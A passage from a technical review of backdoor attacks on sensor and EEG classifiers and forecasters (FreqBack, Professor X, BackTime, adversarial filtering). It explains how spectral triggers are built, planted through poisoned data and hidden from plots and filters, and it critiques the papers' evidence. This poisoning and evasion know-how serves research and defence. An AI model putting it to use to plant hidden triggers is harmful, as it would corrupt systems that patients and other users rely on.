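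The results for the other attacks don't show how much of FreqBack's success comes from an ordinary adversarial effect. FGSM reached only 30.4% on UWave even though the model had been trained on FGSM triggers, so optimising at test time doesn't guarantee success. But FGSM takes a single step under a hard limit, while FreqBack takes many steps with a soft penalty. An ordinary adversarial effect is most likely to inflate the figures on Eye, because the dataset has two classes and any mistake counts as a hit. Every optimised attack scored at least 87% there.

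The final step also limits when the attack is useful. The attacker needs the backdoored model's parameters, which a trainer has, and the complete recording, because the trigger depends on all of it. With a live sensor, the recording is complete only when the window closes, which is too late to add a waveform at the sensor. The attacker would have to change the stored samples before the classifier reads them. Someone with that much access could try an adversarial attack on a model without a backdoor, so the benefit of planting one depends on how much smaller or more reliable it makes the perturbation. The missing control would have measured this. A fixed trigger avoids the timing problem. The forecasting version of FreqBack in *TimeGuard* uses one, applying the same learned pattern to every input.

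## How can a trigger be made from the spectrum of real signals?

FreqBack needs a model to probe, and an attacker who only supplies data doesn't have one. This attacker can instead copy part of the spectrum of one real recording into others. In *Professor X*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2024) designed such an attack on brain-computer interfaces, systems that translate EEG signals into commands or diagnoses. The attacker picks one real recording from each class as that class's trigger, and can therefore steer the classifier to any class.

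### Blending amplitudes

Let $X_k$ be a DFT coefficient of the recording that the attacker alters, and $R_k$ the coefficient of the trigger recording at the same electrode and frequency. At selected electrodes and frequencies, the attacker replaces the amplitude with a weighted average:

$$|\tilde X_k| = (1-\alpha)\,|X_k| + \alpha\,|R_k|$$

All other amplitudes and all the phases stay the same. The inverse DFT turns the new coefficients into a waveform. Liu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.8 and alter a tenth of the frequencies at half of the electrodes, so about 5% of a recording's amplitudes change.

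Their emotion dataset has one-second windows of 200 samples, so neighbouring coefficients are 1 Hz apart. Suppose the trigger recording has magnitude 5 at 40 Hz, and three other recordings have magnitudes 2, 7 and 12. Blending changes the 2 to $0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 5 = 4.4$, the 7 to 5.4 and the 12 to 6.4, so the range shrinks from 10 to 2. The same happens at every selected frequency and electrode, so a model can learn to recognise the trigger as a set of magnitudes close to particular values.

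If $\phi_k$ is the phase of $X_k$, the attack adds

$$\tilde X_k - X_k = \alpha\,\big(|R_k|-|X_k|\big)\,e^{i\phi_k}$$

to each selected coefficient. In the example, the weakest recording gains a 40 Hz oscillation of amplitude 0.024, in step with the one it already has. The strongest recording loses 0.056 from its oscillation. No fixed waveform could make both changes, so the attacker must know each recording's spectrum before altering it. As with FreqBack, this means editing a complete window after the sensor has recorded it. Professor X doesn't need the victim's parameters to do this, however.

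Keeping the phases preserves much of the recording's shape. A sharp spike appears where many sinusoids peak together, and their phases determine when that happens. Attacks on image classifiers had already blended amplitudes in this way.

### Why the labels stay correct

When poisoning the training data, the attacker blends each trigger only into recordings of its own class. For example, a seizure recording receives amplitudes from another seizure recording and keeps its label. Keeping the label consistent with the waveform matters for epilepsy data because specialists recognise seizures by spikes and sharp waves, and could notice a mismatch. Once the model is in use, the attacker blends the trigger for the desired answer into recordings of any class.

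Turner and colleagues' image backdoors were harder to plant when the labels were correct, but EEG may be easier to attack because its content is hard to classify. Even without an attack, the models that Liu and colleagues tested classified only 26% to 51% of recordings correctly. A pattern of amplitudes that reliably accompanies a class can therefore reduce the training loss considerably.

### Choosing electrodes and frequencies

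There are about $4.65 \times 10^{17}$ ways to choose 31 of 62 electrodes, before even considering frequencies. Liu and colleagues search with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out choices and adjusts itself according to a numerical reward. A small convolutional network reads the trigger recording and scores every electrode and frequency. The highest-scoring ones form a candidate, which the attacker uses to poison some data and train a new classifier. The reward for a set of frequencies $F$ and its accompanying electrodes is

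$$\text{reward} = \mathrm{CA} + \lambda\,\mathrm{ASR} + \mu\,\mathrm{dis}(F) + \nu\,\min(F)$$

CA is clean accuracy, $\mathrm{dis}(F)$ is the smallest gap between any two chosen frequencies, and $\min(F)$ is the lowest chosen frequency. Both $\mathrm{dis}(F)$ and $\min(F)$ are measured in positions along the spectrum. The weights are $\lambda=2$, $\mu=0.3$ and $\nu=0.005$. A policy-gradient update then makes choices with high rewards more likely. The search repeats this 250 times and keeps the best candidate.

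The gap term is meant to prevent a filter that removes one band from removing the whole trigger. The last term pushes the trigger toward higher frequencies, where EEG contains environmental noise and Liu and colleagues therefore expect a change to be less visible.

With these weights, spreading the frequencies out adds much more to the score than choosing higher ones. A 200-sample window has 101 distinct frequencies, including zero, and the attack selects about ten of them. Spacing them 11 positions apart adds 3.3 for the gap and almost nothing for height, while packing them into the top ten positions adds 0.3 for the gap and about 0.46 for height. One extra position of spacing adds as much as 15 points of ASR. The search may rarely find widely spaced sets, since 62% of random sets of ten contain two neighbouring frequencies.

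The paper's worked example also conflicts with the reward's aim. It selects positions 2, 3, 5, 7 and 9 from a window of ten samples. In a ten-sample DFT, the highest frequency is at position 5, and position 9 is the mirror image of position 1, the slowest oscillation. If the program numbered frequencies this way, a higher position would not always mean a higher frequency. It probably didn't, because without the gap term the attack stopped working once a filter removed everything above 30 Hz, which suggests that the program had selected high frequencies.

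Liu and colleagues compared their search with random selection and with a genetic algorithm. The ASRs for EEGNet, a compact convolutional network for EEG, were as follows, with search times in brackets:

| Search method | Emotion | Motor imagery | Epilepsy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 77.1% | 85.7% | 72.1% |
| Genetic algorithm | 82.6% (15.2 h) | 100.0% (10.0 h) | 86.2% (30.5 h) |
| Policy gradient | 85.7% (2.5 h) | 100.0% (1.8 h) | 94.4% (5.2 h) |

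Amplitude blending works fairly well even at random electrodes and frequencies. Learning where to put the trigger appears to add 9 to 22 points to the attack success rate. Part of that gain may come from how the search selects the best candidate, because the pseudocode evaluates each one on the test recordings. If the final evaluation used the same recordings, the reported success rates are somewhat too high.

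A supplier doesn't know which architecture the victim will use, so Liu and colleagues also tested choices learned with one model on the other two. The largest drop in ASR was 6.9 points, when choices learned with EEGNet for epilepsy were used against a deeper convolutional network.

### Results on three EEG tasks

The emotion recordings come from 15 people who wore 62 electrodes while watching film clips, and the three classes are happy, neutral and sad. In the motor-imagery data, nine people imagined moving their left hand, right hand, feet or tongue while 22 electrodes recorded them. The epilepsy data come from 23 patients, recorded with 23 electrodes, and the four classes are the periods before, during and after a seizure and the periods far from any seizure. All windows last one second.

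Liu and colleagues built four other attacks with a separate trigger for each class. PatchMT overwrites the first tenth of the window with a constant, and PulseMT adds pulses whose height depends on the class. CompMT scales the whole signal by a different factor for each class, while AdverMT mixes the electrodes. The table gives results in per cent, and the last column shows the strongest of these four attacks.

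| Task | Model | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, Professor X | ASR, Professor X | ASR, best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | EEGNet | 47.7 | 53.5 | 85.7 | 77.8 (PulseMT) |
| Emotion | DeepCNN | 49.7 | 53.4 | 83.2 | 59.6 (PulseMT) |
| Emotion | LSTM | 50.6 | 51.9 | 95.4 | 82.4 (PulseMT) |
| Motor imagery | EEGNet | 32.7 | 32.3 | 100.0 | 86.5 (CompMT) |
| Motor imagery | DeepCNN | 30.1 | 31.5 | 100.0 | 88.7 (CompMT) |
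| Motor imagery | LSTM | 26.4 | 26.4 | 96.6 | 54.8 (CompMT) |
| Epilepsy | EEGNet | 50.8 | 47.7 | 94.4 | 81.0 (PulseMT) |
| Epilepsy | DeepCNN | 44.3 | 46.9 | 82.8 | 88.5 (PulseMT) |
| Epilepsy | LSTM | 46.2 | 44.4 | 86.5 | 80.4 (PulseMT) |

Professor X has the highest attack success rate in eight of the nine cases. On the emotion task it also raises clean accuracy, perhaps because the poisoned recordings are correctly labelled and come from a person whose data the unattacked model was not trained on.

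The perfect scores on motor imagery are less impressive than they look. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, so a classifier with a clean accuracy of 32% has learned little about imagined movement, and an LSTM with 26% has learned almost nothing. Almost any consistent cue could determine such a model's output. PatchMT's constant reached 82% with EEGNet, and changing the signal's overall strength reached 86.5%. Better classifiers exist for this dataset. *Adversarial Filtering Based Evasion and Backdoor Attacks to EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Meng, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports 47.9% accuracy for EEGNet on people absent from its training data, using two-second windows.

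The motor-imagery results are also inconsistent. In a test that varied the share of altered electrodes from 10% to 100%, the ASR was 36.7% and the clean accuracy 23.5% at every setting, including 50%. The main experiment also altered 50% of the electrodes, but its ASR was 100%. The emotion and epilepsy results from the same test look more natural. The ASR rose from 48.5% to 84.6% on emotion and from 81.4% to 97.8% on epilepsy as more electrodes were altered.

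Liu and colleagues depart from the usual definition of ASR by trying every trigger on every test recording, including the trigger for the recording's true class. A model that ignored the triggers would therefore score exactly one in three on emotion and one in four on the other tasks. With balanced classes, EEGNet's ASR under the usual definition would be at least 79% on emotion and 93% on epilepsy, with the minimum reached if every trigger for the true class succeeded. The unusual definition therefore changes the results only modestly.

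For models trained without poisoning, the paper lists attack success rates of exactly 33.3% and 25.0% for all three architectures. These look like theoretical chance levels, since measured rates would probably have differed slightly between models. Measuring them would have been useful because the trigger amplitudes come from a real signal in the target class, and moving a recording's amplitudes 80% of the way towards them could lead even a clean model to predict that class.

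### The poisoning rate

The main results carry a stated poisoning rate of 40%. The comparison of search methods carries a rate of 10%, yet the policy-gradient results there are identical to the main ones for EEGNet on all three tasks, in both clean accuracy and ASR. A separate test of poisoning rates suggests that they belong to 40%:

| Stated poisoning rate | ASR, emotion | ASR, motor imagery | ASR, epilepsy |
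|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 56.6% | 100.0% | 66.7% |
| 10% | 71.8% | 100.0% | 73.4% |
| 20% | 77.3% | 100.0% | 79.9% |
| 40% | 84.9% | 100.0% | 94.4% |

If all three search methods used 40%, the 10% is a labelling error. But if random selection and the genetic algorithm really used 10%, they should be compared with the policy gradient's results of 71.8% on emotion and 73.4% on epilepsy. Random selection reached 77.1% and 72.1%, so the learned choices would have no clear advantage.

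The 40% figure is hard to reconcile with the experiment. In each run, one person's recordings are available for poisoning, another person's form the test set, and everyone else's form the clean training set. Each recording can carry only the trigger for its own class, so there can be no more poisoned examples than the first person has recordings. In the emotion data, that limit is less than 8% of the combined training set. The 40% is probably the share of that person's recordings that the attacker poisons, which would be about 3% of the emotion training set and 5% to 6% of the other two. The attack would then need much less poisoned data than 40% of the training set.

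### Related attacks on EEG

*PoisonEEG* (Song, He and colleagues, 2024) uses the same method with a single target class. It selects one recording from that class, learns which electrodes and frequency bands to alter, and interpolates between the spectrum of that recording and the spectrum of the signal being poisoned. Song, He and colleagues, all of whom also worked on Professor X, tested it on emotion recognition and motor imagery, and describe it as effective without the attacker taking part in the victim model's training.

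*Spatialspectral-Backdoor* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), from a different group, combines a spectral trigger with a method for choosing the electrodes that matter most to the task. It reports an average ASR of 97.12% and a clean accuracy of 85.16% on public brain-computer interface competition data. Compared with Professor X's motor-imagery result, this is stronger evidence that a spectral trigger can work in an accurate classifier. The two attacks can't be ranked by their averages, however, because accuracy depends heavily on the number of classes and on whether the test subjects also appear in the training data.

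Adversarial filtering sounds like a spectral method because engineers normally use filters to remove frequencies. The filter of Meng and colleagues mixes electrodes instead. It is a square matrix $W$ with one row and one column per electrode, and it replaces the reading of electrode $c$ at time $t$ with a weighted sum of all electrodes' readings at the same time:

$$\tilde x_c(t) = \sum_{j} W_{cj}\,x_j(t)$$

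The DFT of this sum is the same weighted sum of the electrodes' DFTs, with the same weights at every frequency. The filter therefore can't single out 40 Hz or introduce a frequency that was absent from every electrode. It can still change an electrode's spectrum by mixing in signals from elsewhere on the scalp, but the trigger is a spatial pattern, not a spectral one.

Meng and colleagues use such a matrix in two ways. They optimise $W$ by gradient descent to mislead an ordinary model. For the backdoor, they start from the identity matrix, which leaves the signal unchanged, and add random numbers for half of the channels, without optimising the result. They filter 5% of the training recordings with this matrix and relabel them with the target class. The victim trains the model as usual, and filtering a new recording with the same matrix activates the backdoor.

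Across three EEG tasks, three neural networks gave the target answer for 90% to 98% of filtered recordings from people absent from the training data. Models trained on clean data did so for only 3% to 21%, so most of the effect came from the poisoning. When each model was trained on a single person's recordings, the ASR ranged from 41% to 97%. Meng and colleagues attribute the lower values to the smaller training sets, in which 5% is only a few poisoned examples.

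The random matrix may distort the signal considerably. The paper gives the variance of the added numbers as 0.05. For 22 electrodes whose signals have been scaled to a standard deviation of 1, this would change an altered channel by an amount comparable to the signal. If 0.05 is instead the standard deviation, which programming libraries usually take as the argument, the change would be roughly a fifth as large. The paper's before-and-after plots show the filter optimised to mislead ordinary models, so they don't show how visible the backdoor's filter is.

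AdverMT, the version that Liu and colleagues used as a comparison, never did much better than chance, but it isn't a close copy of the original backdoor. Liu and colleagues optimised a separate filter for each class to cause mistakes. They also described the original as requiring control of the victim's training, but it needs only a random matrix and some relabelled data. With a single target class, the original reached 93.6% with EEGNet on the same motor-imagery dataset.

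### BackTime's shape-aware loss

Another way to make a trigger resemble real data is to generate it freely but penalise unnatural shapes. *BACKTIME* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) does this to attack forecasting models, such as those for road traffic. The attack inserts a short trigger followed by a target pattern at certain points in the training data, so that the model learns to predict the pattern whenever the trigger appears. A neural network generates the triggers from the preceding readings and a graph of which variables behave alike, built from the low-frequency parts of their DFTs. The Fourier transform helps to find related variables, but the generator doesn't design the trigger's spectrum.

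The trigger lasts four time steps, which is 20 minutes in the traffic data. During these steps, the attack replaces each reading with the last reading before the trigger plus a small deviation $g_i$. A hard limit keeps every deviation within 0.2 standard deviations of the data. The shape-aware loss adds a penalty, averaged over the attacked variables and moments:

$$\ell_{\text{norm}} = \operatorname{avg}\left|\sum_{i=1}^{4} g_i\right|$$

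Lin and colleagues write in their introduction that this loss makes the frequency of the triggers closely match that of normal data. The formula doesn't do this. The sum of a signal's samples is its DFT coefficient at frequency zero, so the penalty only discourages a constant offset. A four-step trigger has two other frequencies, at a quarter and at half of the sampling rate, and the penalty ignores both of them. Three triggers with the same energy illustrate the gap:

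| Deviations | DFT magnitude at zero | At a quarter of the sampling rate | At half the sampling rate | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a,\ a,\ a,\ a$ | $4a$ | 0 | 0 | $4a$ |
| $a,\ a,\ -a,\ -a$ | 0 | $2.8a$ | 0 | 0 |
| $a,\ -a,\ a,\ -a$ | 0 | 0 | $4a$ | 0 |

The formula also doesn't compare the trigger with normal data, so it gives the same penalty whether the real series is smooth or jagged. The explanation in the paper's method section fits the mathematics better. Real series fluctuate, and a trigger whose deviations sum to zero must go both up and down, unless all of them are zero. The amplitude limit probably also contributes much to keeping the trigger inconspicuous.

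Lin and colleagues checked the result with two anomaly detectors, which scored 0.50 to 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In *Mind the Intention*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) obtained scores of 0.66 and 0.73 against BackTime on forecasts for electricity networks, though they designed the comparison to show that their own attack is stealthier. They also found that BackTime and a related attack could produce physically implausible data, such as solar power at night. The shape-aware loss can't prevent this, because deviations that sum to zero include positive values, and adding those to a night-time reading of zero produces solar power at night.

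### Motion sensors

FreqBack measures an average ASR above 90% for its spectral trigger on each of its three datasets that contain accelerometer recordings. Chathoth and Lee (2025), in *Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data*, report similar rates for triggers that a network learns in the time domain. The network takes a phone's accelerometer and gyroscope signals and produces a small waveform to add to them. The training objective rewards the target answer and penalises the waveform's squared size, but has no term for frequency.

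The ASR was 98% and 97% on two activity-recognition datasets and 91% on a dataset for identifying people by their gait. Chathoth and Lee call this a backdoor attack, but they train the classifier only on clean data, so in the terms used here the waveforms are adversarial perturbations. Learned changes to motion data can therefore reach an ASR above 90% without a backdoor, which makes it more important that FreqBack's triggers were not tested on clean models.

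## Can a spectral trigger be seen in a plot of the signal?

A trigger that is small compared with the signal's own fluctuations is hard to see in a plot, whichever domain its designer worked in. Designing it in the frequency domain spreads the change over the whole window, so no single moment stands out, but doesn't make the trigger smaller.

A person can inspect a signal in the time domain by plotting it. Software can reject readings outside a fixed range, or use an outlier detector that learns what normal windows look like and flags those that don't fit. Researchers also measure the distance between a triggered recording and its clean original, for example as the root-mean-square (RMS) difference, the square root of the average squared change. A defender usually can't do this, because only the attacker has the clean original. This distance is a measure of the trigger's size, which is only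 indirect evidence of whether anyone would notice it.

### Parseval's theorem and the 40 Hz trigger

The energy of a signal is the sum of its squared samples. Parseval's theorem states that the DFT preserves this sum, up to the factor $1/N$:

$$\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}|x_n|^2=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}|X_k|^2$$

The theorem holds because sinusoids at different DFT frequencies are orthogonal. The product of one with the complex conjugate of another sums to zero over the window, so the signal's total energy is the sum of the energies of its sinusoids.

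The 40 Hz trigger from the earlier example has amplitude 0.1 in a window of 200 samples, so its energy, the sum of its squared samples, is 1. Its two frequency-domain coefficients each have magnitude 10 and give the same energy, $(10^2+10^2)/200=1$. The white noise around it has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the noise has an average energy of $200\times0.5^2=50$. The trigger therefore has 2% of the noise power, or about 17 decibels less ($10\log_{10}0.02\approx-17$).

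This trigger moves no point by more than about 3 mm on a plot 10 cm high that runs from −1.5 to 1.5, while the noise typically moves points by 17 mm. Checking the window's total energy wouldn't help either, because that energy has a standard deviation of 5 across clean windows, five times the energy of the trigger.

Other triggers with the same energy are also hard to detect. The table compares the sinusoid with a single spike and with five 20-millisecond pulses, the pattern that Meng and colleagues used. The last two columns give the share of windows in which at least one sample exceeds four standard deviations of the noise, first for triggers with energy 1 and then for the same triggers at five times the amplitude.

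| Trigger | Samples changed | Largest change | Windows over the limit | Windows over the limit, trigger five times taller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Single spike | 1 | 1.00 | 3.5% | about 100% |
| Five pulses | 20 | 0.22 | 1.5% | 55% |
| 40 Hz sinusoid | 160 | 0.095 | 1.5% | 11% |

When the trigger has 2% of the noise power, the limit catches almost nothing, whatever the trigger's shape. Spreading the energy helps when the trigger is larger. At half the noise power, the spike is obvious, but the sinusoid usually passes undetected.

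These figures depend on the noise level. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, the same sinusoid would be a clear ripple. Averaging 100 windows that carry the trigger in the same phase can also reveal it, because the noise shrinks to 0.05 while the ripple stays at 0.1. But a defender would have to know which windows to average, and FreqBack and Professor X both make a different waveform for each recording.

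### FreqBack's plots

Huang and colleagues plot triggered EEG recordings from their Eye dataset for six attacks and two classifiers. They write that FreqBack "perturbs fewer positions under smaller budgets" than the other attacks, and take this as evidence that it is stealthy in the time domain. They give no figures for either.

The claim is hard to reconcile with the paper's plots of the triggers' spectra. For the LSTM on the same dataset, FreqBack's highest peak is about seven times as high as PGD's. By Parseval's theorem, the trigger with more energy in its spectrum also has more energy in its waveform, but a higher peak doesn't necessarily mean more total energy. Suppose PGD's energy were spread evenly over all 200 coefficients. A FreqBack trigger with only one mirrored pair of nonzero coefficients, each seven times as large as PGD's, would have about half of PGD's energy. With three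 such pairs, it would have about one and a half times PGD's energy.

FreqBack could therefore have the smaller budget only if its energy were in very few frequencies. But a waveform made of few frequencies extends over the whole window, so the trigger could change "fewer positions" only if it were confined to a few of the 14 channels.

FreqBack only penalises the size of its triggers, so they might not pass a range check. A waveform is also relatively easy to hide in EEG. Greenhouse gas concentrations, another of the eight datasets, probably form a smoother curve, on which a ripple would be easier to notice.

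### Professor X's high-frequency reward

Liu and colleagues offer a more useful comparison because they plot the same attack with and without the reward for choosing high frequencies. For each class in their three datasets, they overlay a clean recording and its triggered version and plot the difference below. They describe the two curves as almost the same when the reward is used, but they call the triggered EEG "conspicuous" when it isn't, so by their account a trigger built in the frequency domain can be visible.

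Environmental noise may help to mask changes at high frequencies, as they expected, but the blending formula suggests a second reason, which is that the change itself is smaller. Moving the amplitude $|X_k|$ 80% of the way to the trigger recording's $|R_k|$, at one frequency and its mirror image, adds a waveform with energy

$$\frac{2\times0.8^2\,\big(|R_k|-|X_k|\big)^2}{N}$$

EEG is weaker at high frequencies, so the clean and triggered signals both have small amplitudes there, and the difference between them is also small. If amplitudes at 80 Hz are a tenth of those at 8 Hz, the same relative change in amplitude has a hundredth of the energy at 80 Hz.

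This effect may be extreme in the emotion data. Liu and colleagues filtered those recordings to keep 0.3 to 50 Hz but sampled them at 200 Hz, so the upper half of the available frequencies was nearly empty before the attack. Replacing one tiny amplitude there with another would hardly change the plot. They mention no such filter for the other two datasets.

An overlay makes a trigger easier to spot because the reader can compare the poisoned signal with the clean original. But it shows only one recording per class, which the attack's designers picked, and Liu and colleagues report no distance measure that would show whether those recordings are typical.

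### TSBA and the sawtooth

Jiang and colleagues measured the size of TSBA's triggers, which aren't spectral because they come from a network that works in the time domain. The RMS of the trigger averaged 2.1% of the signal's range over 13 datasets, well below the 10% at which the attack clips each change. The 40 Hz sinusoid in the example is about as large, with an RMS of 0.071, or 2.6% of the typical range of the noise.

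The RMS varied around this average. It was between 0.8% and 2.1% on seven of the datasets, all with a single channel, so the average for the other six was about 2.9%. Five of those six have several channels. The largest 1% of values were well above the overall RMS, at 3.9% to 7.2% on the first seven datasets, so the trigger is stronger at some moments than at others.

Jiang and colleagues also plot a heartbeat recording and a seismic recording, each as a waveform and as a spectrum. They describe the difference between the triggered and clean versions as imperceptible in both kinds of plot. They write that human inspectors can't detect the triggered recordings, but they didn't test this with people.

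The attack compared with TSBA uses repeated mains-electricity noise, which is closer to a spectral trigger. In the plot, the noise caused "a suspicious sawtooth effect across the entire signal", so spreading the trigger over the window was not enough to hide it. But the noise was also much larger than TSBA's trigger, at 10% of the signal's range and about 23 times the energy. The plot therefore doesn't show how much the repeating shape and the size each contributed to the sawtooth effect.

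### Narrow pulses

The narrow pulses in early attacks on EEG are easier to see than a sinusoid of equal energy because they are more than twice as high and have sharp edges that recur at regular intervals. Meng and colleagues write that the poisoned recordings "looked like normal EEG", but Liu and colleagues class the pulses as non-stealthy, along with the sawtooth, sine and chirp triggers that Meng and colleagues tried in a later version. The classification of the sine is relevant here because a fixed sine is the simplest spectral trigger.

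Much of the disagreement may come from amplitude. Meng and colleagues set the height of the pulses relative to the standard deviation of each dataset's raw EEG:

| EEG task | Pulse height, share of standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Response to spelling errors | 10% to 30% |
| Imagined movement | 50% to 150% |
| Response to flashed images (P300) | 0.1% to 1% |

In the noise of the running example, pulses at 150% would have about 22% of the noise power, eleven times the power of the 40 Hz trigger. Pulses at 1% would be far too small to see. The example in the main article comes from the P300 data, where the pulses are smallest, and the other two examples are in the supplement. Liu and colleagues tested pulses of 30% and 80%.

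The P300 result also shows that visibility depends on whether the data is plotted before or after filtering. Pulses at 1% of the raw standard deviation gave an attack success rate of 98% with EEGNet, probably because slow drift dominates the raw recordings. The preprocessing filter removes the drift, so the pulses become a much larger part of what the classifier receives. Meng and colleagues plot the recording before and after filtering and consider it normal-looking both times, but in general a trigger that is invisible in a plot of raw data could be visible once the data is filtered.

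### Does anyone look at the data?

Whether a trigger is visible in a plot matters only if someone looks at the plot. Meng and colleagues argue that users of brain-computer interfaces usually don't inspect raw EEG, and the size of the datasets supports this argument. The emotion data that Liu and colleagues used contain about 153,000 one-second windows with 62 electrodes each, or 9.5 million traces. Viewing one trace per second would take 110 days. A defender could plot a small sample, but would probably see few poisoned recordings if the poisoning rate were low.

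Specialists read EEG from epilepsy patients by eye, and a training set of 242 smartwatch recordings, like the one for RacketSports, would take an afternoon to plot. For most sensor data, though, passing automatic checks is probably more important to an attacker than deceiving someone who looks at a plot.

There is little evidence on such checks. Meng and colleagues clipped the P300 signals to between −10 and 10 during ordinary preprocessing, and their pulses still worked as triggers. Clipping is a weak test because it limits extreme values without flagging the recording, and it barely affects a small ripple. A detector trained on the normal shape of each window would be a harder test.

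### Missing tests with readers and detectors

None of the papers behind FreqBack, Professor X, TSBA and the narrow pulses measured how often people spot a triggered recording or ran an outlier detector on the waveforms. The defences they tested examine the model or its responses instead. BackTime was tested against anomaly detectors, but its triggers are short segments designed in the time domain, so those results don't show whether spectral triggers can be detected. The claim that spectral triggers are invisible therefore rests on example figures. The only systematic distance measure, TSBA's RMS, applies to a different kind of trigger.

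The missing test of whether people can see a trigger in a plotted signal could follow one done with images. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), 20 people were told what triggers typically look like, then tried to pick the poisoned image from groups of five. They chose wrongly 80.2% of the time, about the same as the 80% expected from guessing. The same design would work with five windows of EEG and people experienced in reading it.

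*FlowMur* (2023), a paper on audio backdoors, used a test closer to a defender's situation. Its 20 volunteers heard a mixture of mostly clean recordings and judged each one clean or suspicious, without an original for comparison. The paper justifies this design by noting that an added whistle changes a recording, but a listener may find nothing odd about a whistle. The same reasoning applies to sensors, where a trigger that resembles ordinary interference could avoid suspicion even if it is far from the clean data.

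Distance measures can still be informative. In *Sneaky Spikes* (2023), 25 people looked for triggers in images made from the data of event cameras, which record changes in brightness. At a more visible setting, 96% of them found the trigger, and the results agreed with a standard measure of image similarity. But *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) compared ten attacks on image classifiers and found that measures of stealth can disagree substantially, even when they are all based on the input. A low RMS alone would therefore be weak evidence that a sensor trigger is hard to notice.

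## Does a spectral trigger survive filtering and resampling?

A filter that removes all of a trigger's frequencies also removes the trigger. An attacker who expects filtering therefore has to spread the trigger over many frequencies or hide it among frequencies that the victim needs. The most direct evidence comes from Professor X, an attack by Liu and colleagues. Its attack success rate (ASR) stayed above 80% under two filters and a change of sampling rate. But when they dropped the rule that spreads the trigger's frequencies out, one of the filters cut the ASR to chance on two of their three datasets.

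In these tests, the filter acts on data that already contain the trigger. A filter that runs before the attacker inserts the trigger cannot remove it, so whether the trigger survives also depends on where the attacker inserts it.

### What a filter does to a sinusoid

A linear filter replaces each sample with a fixed weighted sum of samples around it. If the input is a sinusoid, every term in that sum is a delayed copy of the same sinusoid, and delaying a sinusoid only changes its phase. The output is therefore the same sinusoid with a new amplitude and phase. Apart from effects at the edges of the window, the DFT coefficients before and after the filter are related by

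$$Y_k = H_k X_k, \qquad H_k = \sum_m h_m\, e^{-2\pi i km/N}$$

where $h_m$ is the weight on the sample $m$ steps back. A filter can weaken, strengthen or delay an oscillation, but it can't move it to another frequency.

An ideal 30 Hz low-pass filter has $H_k = 1$ up to 30 Hz and $H_k = 0$ above. The trigger in the running example lies entirely at 40 Hz, so this filter removes it, and no later training can recover it.

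Real filters are less abrupt. A fourth-order Butterworth filter, a common design, with a 30 Hz cutoff still passes about 24% of the amplitude at 40 Hz when the sampling rate is 200 Hz. The trigger's coefficient falls from 10 to 2.4, but the noise at 40 Hz falls by the same factor, from a typical 7.1 to 1.7. The trigger therefore stands out just as strongly at its own frequency, but it becomes a smaller part of the whole input because lower-frequency noise passes at full strength. Its power drops from 2% of the noise power to about 0.4%, which probably makes it harder to learn.

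### Time shifts

A delay of $d$ samples multiplies the $k$th Fourier coefficient by $e^{-2\pi i kd/N}$, which has magnitude 1, so the delay changes only the phase. At a sampling rate of 200 Hz, a 40 Hz cycle lasts five samples, so each sample of delay shifts its phase by 72 degrees and a delay of five samples restores it.

The magnitude stays at 10 only if the oscillation continues past the edges of the window. FreqBack and Professor X compute a separate waveform for each stored window, so the oscillation stops at the window's edges. If the victim joins the windows and cuts them again with the boundaries shifted by half a window, each new window contains the end of one trigger and the start of another. A 40 Hz trigger that fills only half of a window has a magnitude of 5 instead of 10, with the rest of its energy at neighbouring frequencies. Neither paper tests its trigger on windows that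 have been cut again.

### Resampling and aliasing

Lowering the sampling rate also lowers the Nyquist frequency. What happens to a trigger above the new limit depends on whether the software filters the signal first. Suppose it simply keeps every fourth sample, which reduces the rate from 200 to 50 Hz. Sample $m$ of the new signal is sample $4m$ of the old one, so the trigger becomes

$$0.1\sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi\cdot 40\cdot 4m}{200}\right) = 0.1\sin(1.6\pi m) = -0.1\sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi\cdot 10\,m}{50}\right)$$

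The last step uses the fact that adding or subtracting whole turns doesn't change a sine. The samples are now exactly those of a 10 Hz oscillation with its sign reversed. Other rates have other effects:

| New rate | Method | Nyquist frequency | What happens to the 40 Hz trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Hz | Keep every second sample | 50 Hz | Stays at 40 Hz |
| 50 Hz | Keep every fourth sample | 25 Hz | Reappears at 10 Hz |
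| 50 Hz | Ideal 25 Hz low-pass filter, then keep every fourth sample | 25 Hz | Disappears |
| 40 Hz | Keep every fifth sample | 20 Hz | Becomes a constant |

At 40 Hz, every sample falls at the same point in the trigger's cycle, so the sampled trigger is a constant. Its size depends on the trigger's phase and is zero here.

The aliased trigger keeps its amplitude of 0.1, but there is more noise at its frequency because noise from 40, 60 and 90 Hz also folds onto 10 Hz. The trigger's coefficient is now 2.5 and the noise's is typically 3.5, so their ratio has fallen from 1.4 to 0.7. Proper downsampling routines would delete the trigger because they filter first, but taking every fourth entry of an array applies no filter.

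### Preprocessing before training or only at inference

The effect of the Butterworth filter also depends on when the user applies it. Suppose a model trained on unfiltered windows gives the target answer when the coefficient at 40 Hz is large. The coefficient's typical magnitude is 12.2 with the trigger and 7.1 without. If the user adds the filter only after deployment, these values fall to 2.9 and 1.7, and the model responds to both as it would to windows without a trigger. If the user also filters the training data, the values are 2.9 and 1.7 during training too, and the model can learn to distinguish them.

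Likewise, a model trained on a trigger with ten altered frequencies may not respond when a filter leaves only three of them. If the model is trained on filtered data, it can learn to respond to those three.

Filtering only at inference is therefore harder for the attacker to overcome, but it may also lower the model's clean accuracy, because the model wasn't trained on filtered signals. A downloaded model may also accept only its original sampling rate. A user who lowers the rate then has to interpolate back to the original rate, and doing both steps properly amounts to low-pass filtering.

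Someone who downloads a model backdoored with FreqBack can filter inputs only at inference, unless they retrain the model. In the Professor X attack, the victim trains a model on poisoned data and can preprocess the data first. Liu and colleagues tested this case.

### Professor X's preprocessing tests

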